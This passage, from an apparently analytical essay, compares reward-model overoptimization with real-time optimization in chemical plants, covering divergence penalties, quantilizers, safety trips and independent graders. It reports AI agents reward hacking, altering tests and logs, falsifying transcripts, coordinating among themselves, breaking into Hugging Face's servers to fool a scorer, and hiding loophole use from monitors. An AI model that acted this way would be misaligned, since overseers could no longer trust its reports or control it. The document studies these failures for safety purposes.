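Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one response, which it overrates by 100 and which the reference policy produces one time in a million. Its average squared error on the reference policy's responses is 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, so a test on ordinary responses would find a typical error of only 0.1. Moving 1 percent of the probability to the overrated response raises the average error to 1, just under the formula's limit of 1.005. The KL divergence gives no similar limit, because it would still be 0.08 nats if the response were overrated by a million.

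### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this weakness exists when the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

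The proof assigns a total probability of c/t to responses that score above t, for some fixed c, and then raises t. Those responses add at least about c to the average score, however rare they become. With c = 10, in the heavy-tailed case below, where a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row. In the light-tailed case, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ, the average rises by 10.

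| t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |

With a heavy tail, the same increase can take fewer and fewer nats, so no limit on KL divergence prevents it, whereas with a light tail it still takes about 10 nats. In the last row, the policy behaves as before 99.9 percent of the time, so its true reward barely changes unless true rewards are heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though the policy in the theorem ends up no better than the reference policy rather than much worse.

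They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for strings with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Choosing the best of more than a million samples would produce the same divergence.

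Kwa and colleagues conclude that these reward models are light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. That makes the theorem less worrying for now, but it leaves Gao and colleagues' decline unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, and give an example. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses, and its scores for responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors twice as large as that standard deviation. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre responses. However strictly the optimizer selects, average quality approaches one standard deviation above the mean and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but very high scores favor the better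 of the mediocre responses.)

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence than find a policy with almost no divergence. A reward with an upper limit prevents the problem because its tail can't be heavy, but the limit can distort the objective. In their example, a stock-trading agent has no reason to avoid enormous losses because its reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss.

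### Chi-squared penalties

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence rises as the KL divergence falls, so a chi-squared budget would stop the policy. The budget works because the scores have finite variance. If the probability of a score exceeding t were t^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence for the same change would also shrink toward zero.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give another argument for chi-squared penalties. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on the reference policy's behavior. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages there, so that the proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated component. A policy can raise the average of that component by at most √χ². Therefore

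gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1.5 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same increase takes a divergence of 9, the true reward is not guaranteed to rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, because a single unusual action can change everything that follows. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms and then spends 99 steps there. The reference policy picks the left room 1 percent of the time, and the new policy picks it 99 percent of the time. A KL penalty on actions, averaged over all 100 steps, is only 0.045 nats, because the policies differ at only one step. But the agent spends nearly all its time in a room that the reference policy rarely visits, and the chi-squared divergence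 between the occupancy measures is close to 100. If developers treat a chatbot's whole response as one action, the two kinds of penalty compare the same probabilities.

Penalties on occupancy measures gave higher true rewards than penalties on actions in all four settings tested: RLHF and simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true objective was total commuting time. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and tended to be less sensitive to the choice of weight. The occupancy measures are too large to compute exactly, so a separate neural network has to estimate the divergence, and that network could also be wrong.

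Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, needs no such network. It changes one line of DPO, which treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. χPO adds the ratio itself:

β [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)].

To make a response 10,000 times as likely, DPO needs comparisons that imply a reward advantage of about 9.2β, while χPO needs an implied advantage of about 10,000β.

Huang and colleagues' proof supports the view that overoptimization happens at least partly because the algorithm uses the comparisons badly, rather than because they contain too little information. χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, while DPO, given the same comparisons, has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that some reward function explains people's choices, which is impossible if, for example, their preferences go in a circle. Huang and colleagues show that without this assumption, no algorithm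 can have this guarantee in general. χPO also held up better than DPO in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits every response separately. It ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the responses in that fraction. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cutoff as the lowest score that the reference policy exceeds with probability at most q.

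No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q at 1 percent, a harmful response that the reference policy writes once in a million times can appear at most once in 10,000 times. This holds whatever score the reward model gives it. The three kinds of limit rate this policy and the earlier 1 percent shift very differently:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Worst-case chance of the one-in-a-million response |
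|---|---|---|---|
| 1% shifted to that response | 0.08 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |

The quantilizer is a hundred times less likely to give the harmful response, even though it looks far more dangerous by KL divergence and equally dangerous by chi-squared. Best-of-n sampling provides the same kind of protection, since it can't make any response more than n times as likely. In Gao and colleagues' largest test, n was 60,000, so that protection was very weak.

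Demski and Garrabrant compare a quantilizer to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This works only if most of the heap is good, so they ask where a trusted distribution would come from. They also worry about how to set q, because lowering it seems to improve performance but raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem how an agent could adjust a similar threshold as it gains experience.

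Heavy-tailed errors also make quantilizers less useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward of responses that score above a cutoff falls back to the overall average as the cutoff rises. A high cutoff then adds risk with almost no improvement in true reward.

### Penalties and limits for single responses

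*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a method for best-of-n sampling that comes closer to a plant's validity domain. The method samples as usual but subtracts a penalty from the score of each response that is unlike the policy's typical ones. If a strange response scores 8 and an ordinary one scores 6, a penalty of 3 on the strange one means the ordinary one is chosen. The paper trains the penalty on grade-school math problems and also tests it on harder math and on unrelated reasoning tasks. These tests matter because the penalty relies on a detector of unusual responses, which also has a validity domain.

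An optimizer can also exploit errors in any learned boundary. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that choose the highest-scoring response among those that a learned safety check accepts. If the check wrongly accepts an unsafe response, the system may choose it. How often this happens depends on how frequently the reference policy generates unsafe responses that pass the check, and on how high those responses can score.

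Suppose 1 percent of accepted responses are unsafe, and their scores have the same mean as those of the safe ones but twice the standard deviation. If both distributions are normal, the highest-scoring response is unsafe about 2 percent of the time with ten samples, 40 percent with a thousand and almost always with a hundred thousand. An SVM fitted around plant data could fail in the same way. If its boundary mistakenly includes a region with no data and the model overrates that region, the optimizer would favor it.

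Training with checkable rewards is a different way to deal with extrapolation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how developers replace the learned reward with a program that runs unit tests on code or compares a math answer with the right one. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it can't be heavy-tailed. The program also applies the same test however far the policy has moved, whereas a reward model may become less accurate. Both facts weaken the case for a KL penalty, so dropping it is less risky than it would be with a learned reward.

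But a test rewards only what it measures. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that works through the problem and is right 20 percent of the time earns less than one that guesses, is right 25 percent of the time, and then writes a plausible derivation. The survey lists guessed answers and fabricated reasoning among the failures of this kind of training. Without a KL penalty, the objective also doesn't preserve the reference policy's tone or readability unless the developer adds a reward for them.

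### Errors inside the data

The idea of limiting how far an optimizer can leave the data carries over from plants to language models, but a KL penalty is a poor substitute for a hull. Engineers draw a hull around the data that trained their model, while AI developers usually measure distance from a reference policy. If the reward model's comparisons came from a different policy, a response can be common under the reference policy and still be unlike anything in the comparisons. Quantilizers and penalties on single responses are closer counterparts to a hull because they limit each response individually, but they don't show where the comparisons lie either.

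Both kinds of limit also rule out improvements outside the data. A hull around the data excludes the cubic plant's true maximum, at 1.8, along with the bad setting at 4. A strict KL penalty would have excluded Xu and colleagues' pessimistically trained policy, which did well far from the data.

Neither validity domains nor divergence penalties help when the model is wrong within the region the data covers. In the Williams-Otto reactor, the fitted model predicted that 84 degrees would be better than 89.7 because it omitted a reaction. If the plant had often run at both temperatures, any reasonable boundary would have included both, and the optimizer would still have chosen the worse one.

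A language model can make the same kind of mistake while staying close to its reference policy. Suppose the reference policy pads 30 percent of its answers and the reward model has learned to score padded answers higher. A policy that pads 90 percent of its answers has a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats from the reference policy and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7, and no answer has become more than three times as likely. KL budgets, chi-squared budgets and quantilizers that are loose enough to allow useful training would all allow this. A detector of unusual responses wouldn't flag the padded answers either, since they were common from the start.

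## Optimizers that can act on their own scoring

The remedies borrowed from process control assume that an optimizer can't change the instruments used to judge it. In a plant this is nearly always true, because the optimizer only computes values for a fixed list of settings. If the thermometer on a furnace wall reads low, the optimizer will run the furnace too hot, but it can't tamper with the thermometer. An AI agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps, may be able to tamper with how it is measured. Its tests, its activity logs and the program that grades it are often on computers it can reach, and it can mislead the people who check its work. This is probably the strongest objection to the comparison, because using measurements to correct errors fails if the optimizer can change the measurements.

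### Exploiting an error and creating one

So far, each option x has had a fixed error e(x) in the score f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). Now let s be the state of whatever produces the score, such as the test files, the logs, the grading program or the raters' standards. The score is then f(x) + e(x, s). Passive exploitation means choosing an x with a large error without changing s, while active interference means choosing an x that changes s.

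Suppose a coding agent has three options, and the developer later audits the result using the logs:

| Option | True value | Score | Value according to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Exploit weak tests | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Alter the tests and the logs | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An optimizer that maximizes the score chooses the third option. If that option weren't available, it would choose the second. The score would then predict a rise of 30, but the audit would show a fall of 40, so the trust-region test would reject the change. With the third option, the score and the audit both rise by 40, so the test accepts it with a perfect ratio of 1. The raters in the earlier example also approved steps that made things worse, but their bias existed before the optimizer started.

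The inequality for the optimizer's loss still holds because e(x, s) depends only on x when x determines s. But data collected before the interference give no information about the new errors, and measurements taken afterwards may contain those errors.

A plant can come closer to this than the objection suggests. Suppose the thermometer on the furnace wall has its own cooling air, and each unit of air makes it read 0.2 degrees low without cooling the wall. If engineers let the optimizer set this air flow, up to a maximum of 50 units, modifier adaptation will measure its effect on the reading and raise it to 50, even though the optimizer has no representation of changing its own instrument. The thermometer then reads 10 degrees low, so when the optimizer raises throughput from 100 to 110, the wall reaches 260 degrees while the reading stays at 250.

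Engineers can prevent this by checking whether each variable on the list could affect an instrument. An agent with a command line has no such list, since it can write any command.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* arranges reward hacking in four levels, from passive to active. At the first level, policies exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery. At the second, they fabricate reasoning that leads to an acceptable answer. At the third, they exploit the biases of a particular judge, and at the fourth, they alter tests, logs or other parts of the environment. The third level can fall on either side of the line drawn here, because flattering a judge doesn't change s, but persuading a rater to apply a different standard to later responses does.

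Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their scaling laws may break down abruptly once models can manipulate the proxy, and advised caution in extrapolating from them. The laws describe optimization against a fixed reward model, so an agent that alters its grader could raise its score without following them.

### A test with three results

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the result depended on how it treated those attempts:

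| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | outside the reliable range |

For example, suppose a model properly solves three of ten long tasks, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if the tasks it cheated on are left out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon in the first case and within it in the other two.

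METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the model's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR counts as cheating both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In the examples it gives, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. This deliberately breaks the rules, but it is closer to passive exploitation than to interference because the model didn't change its scoring. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model that come closer to interference, including attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct.

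### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

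METR concluded that the agents, who had already worked out how to produce the answers, joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. From a published paper about the test, they had inferred that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to make improper answers appear legitimate. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that learning how to deceive or tamper with the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack.

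At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records. About 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, and as far as METR could tell, these were all small tests. METR saw no agent find a general way to fool the scorer during the period it investigated, which ended on July 13.

The agents expected a check that did not exist. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Like a plant optimizer, they chose actions that suited a mistaken model, in this case a model of their scorer. They also passed over an option that would have earned full marks, much as the reactor's optimizer passed over the settings at 89.7 degrees.

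Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only seeking its own score. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases. That might account for the behavior, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how it arose in training.

The conditions were unusual. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent assigned one of those programs could pass only by cheating.

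### What models learn from hacking in training

Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned reward hacking in the company's training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. If this holds generally, models that passively exploit scoring errors during training could become more likely to actively interfere with their scoring later.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with public models. They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose scoring had deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them in most runs. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and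 two of the four exploited them.

Broader misbehavior was much less consistent. In the worst run of the second version, the model misbehaved in an average of 12.8 percent of cases across six evaluations. Most of that came from one evaluation, which tested whether it would frame a colleague. It misbehaved in 65 percent of cases there and in an average of 2.4 percent on the other five. When the researchers combined the two versions, the largest model misbehaved less than before. In two models, the documents had already increased misbehavior before any reward training, which did not happen in Anthropic's study.

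Golechha and colleagues therefore provide only partial support for the idea that reward hacking spreads into other misconduct. They also found that, with a KL penalty, one model more often exploited a loophole without mentioning it in its written reasoning. They present this result tentatively, but if it holds generally, a penalty meant to limit reward hacking could also make it harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

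### Does Goodhart's law apply to controllers?

Part of the objection concerns what kind of process an agent is. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two meanings of optimization. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, can try any option and get feedback on it, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a guided missile, follows a single path, on which every action counts and changes what it can do next. A chess program does both, since it searches through possible moves and then plays one in a real game. Demski would judge the search by how good its chosen moves are according to the program's model, and the whole program by its results in real games.

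David Manheim, co-author of the four-part classification of Goodhart's law, then asked how the four types apply to selection and to control. In his rocket example, engineers can test many designs and select one, but the guidance system has to control the rocket in a single flight. He thinks regressional and extremal Goodhart are mainly dangers for selection, while causal Goodhart matters more in control because a controller can't return to its starting conditions after changing them.

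Demski replied that it might be better to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, perhaps with an exception for the causal type. A selection process has an explicit score, which an observer can compare with the true goal. A controller may have no written objective, so the observer has to infer one from its behavior and has no separate proxy to compare it with. If the controller plans with a model, the planning is selection, and the law applies to it. Manheim agreed that overoptimization works differently in control but thought the connections were still worth studying. Demski then withdrew the claim that the categories don't apply to controllers, saying they are just more complicated to apply. Both described their ideas as vague.

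Real-time optimization (RTO) is a good test because it combines the two processes, first searching a model, where it can try bad settings without harm, and then acting on a plant, where its settings affect every hour of production. *110th Anniversary*, a paper comparing RTO methods, distinguishes those that optimize repeatedly from those that use feedback control. But Marchetti and colleagues showed that modifier adaptation fits both descriptions.

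The two-step method fully met Demski's first standard on the Williams-Otto reactor, because it found the point where the model predicted the highest profit, but by the other standard it lost almost 10 dollars a second. This agrees with Demski's view that the error enters through selection, though the loss appears only when the method acts as a controller.

The furnace with the air-cooled thermometer supports the retraction. Skogestad (2025), in *Optimization Using Feedback Control*, lists purely data-based control among the main ways to optimize a plant in real time. Such a controller has no model on which to compare options, but it would still raise the air flow, because each increase lowers the reading and allows more throughput. Goodhart's law therefore applies to this controller as well.

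During the exchange, Demski also said he thought the term "wireheading", in which an agent takes over its own reward signal, makes sense only if the agent has partial access to the true value and cuts that connection. A search confined to a model has no such connection. A plant has one through its sensors and an agent through its grader, so active interference is a control problem.

Developers nevertheless often treat a test of an agent as selection. They run many copies, read the scores and discard everything else, which assumes that a test run doesn't change the outside world. That assumption was false in July, when the test runs affected another company's servers.

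### Alarms, trips and relief valves

Plants have safeguards that don't depend on the optimizer being right. If the pressure in a reactor rises too far, an alarm alerts an operator. If it keeps rising, an automatic shutdown system, called a trip, cuts off the feed. At a still higher pressure, a relief valve opens because the pressure overcomes its spring. None of these safeguards uses the optimizer's model or responds to the optimizer's commands.

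How much these safeguards help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous once in 10 years, the operator fails to stop the rise one time in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the pressure exceeds the limit about once in 10,000 years. But suppose the controller, the alarm and the trip share a sensor, and one dangerous rise in 20 happens because that sensor reads low. The alarm and the trip miss all of these rises, so the pressure exceeds the limit about once in 200 years. Adding a relief valve that fails one time in 100 lengthens this to about 20,000 years, because the valve doesn't use the sensor.

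IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, therefore requires engineers to keep the ordinary control system separate from the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. This separation is meant to keep faults in the control system from compromising the safety system's performance. Engineers also have to assess whether a single cause could disable several layers of protection. The standard allows some sharing if they can show that failures with a common cause are rare enough.

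These layers protect equipment and people but not profit, so the two-step method's 5 percent loss on the reactor wouldn't set off any alarm. Similarly, a monitor that stops an agent from breaking into a server does nothing about padded answers.

The calculation also assumes that nothing in the plant looks for gaps in the protection. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of forbidden actions, independently each time. If an agent can try 300 different ways of taking such an action, with no consequences when it is caught, it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A trip avoids this problem by keeping the plant shut down until a person resets it. If a monitor did the same, each agent would have only one attempt and a 1 percent chance of success. With 1,200 agents, about 12 would still get through, and the others could copy them if the agents could communicate.

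### What an independent grader would need

An independent trip has its own sensor. For an AI grader or monitor, the equivalent is a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't write to. OpenAI's records only partly met this condition, because some agents falsified entries in the transcripts that METR later read. The monitor also needs its own way to stop a run, on systems that the agent can't change.

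The grader's errors should also differ from the agent's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that when one language model judges another, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots. METR faced a similar problem in its own investigation. Three people had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing and failed to point out deception. METR didn't notice the model lying about its findings, but couldn't rule that out.

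A grader from another company, trained on different data, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because models from different companies still learn from much of the same text. The ensemble experiments had the same limit when separately trained reward models shared mistakes. Human reviewers who read only an AI's summaries aren't fully independent either. They need to read some of the original records, chosen by someone other than the AI.

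Finally, developers have to keep at least one monitor out of the training objective. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 violations, and training then penalizes everything it detects. If the policy learns to avoid only those 90, the monitor detects nothing while 10 violations remain. METR's June evaluation credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which leaves less pressure to hide intentions there. METR also found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

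Plant engineers test a safety trip by feeding it a false signal and checking that it activates. Developers can test a monitor in a similar way, by inserting known violations into the records and counting how many it finds. This count only measures how well the monitor detects violations like those the testers invented. The monitor may find a smaller share of the violations that an agent chose because they were hard to detect.

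### The case for ordinary exploitation

A defender of the comparison with plants could reply that most reward hacking observed so far still exploits a flawed score. Golechha and colleagues' models used loopholes that the researchers had built into the tests. The cheating METR described in June exploited weaknesses in the test environment without altering the scoring. Even in July, many of the agents could earn their score only by improper means, and the agents had many more possible actions than a plant optimizer. In the transcripts METR examined, the agents' reasoning about altering records always concerned the automatic scorer. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

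This reply is probably right about how common the two kinds of behavior are, but it doesn't fully explain the July incident. Passive exploitation follows errors that a score actually has, whereas these agents spent days trying to defeat a check they wrongly believed was part of the scorer. They also tried to alter the evidence, and a few succeeded on a small scale. Whether they intended this as a person would is less important for safety than it might seem. The furnace optimizer corrupted its thermometer without any intention, and in both cases someone had left the instrument within the optimizer's reach.

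The evidence of active interference in that incident is strong, but it doesn't show how often agents interfere in ordinary use. Both METR reports concern OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could require METR to remove non-public information before publication. METR thinks its 7 percent figure for falsified transcripts is somewhat too low, because the AI reviewers missed at least one case and more extensive falsification would have been harder to find.
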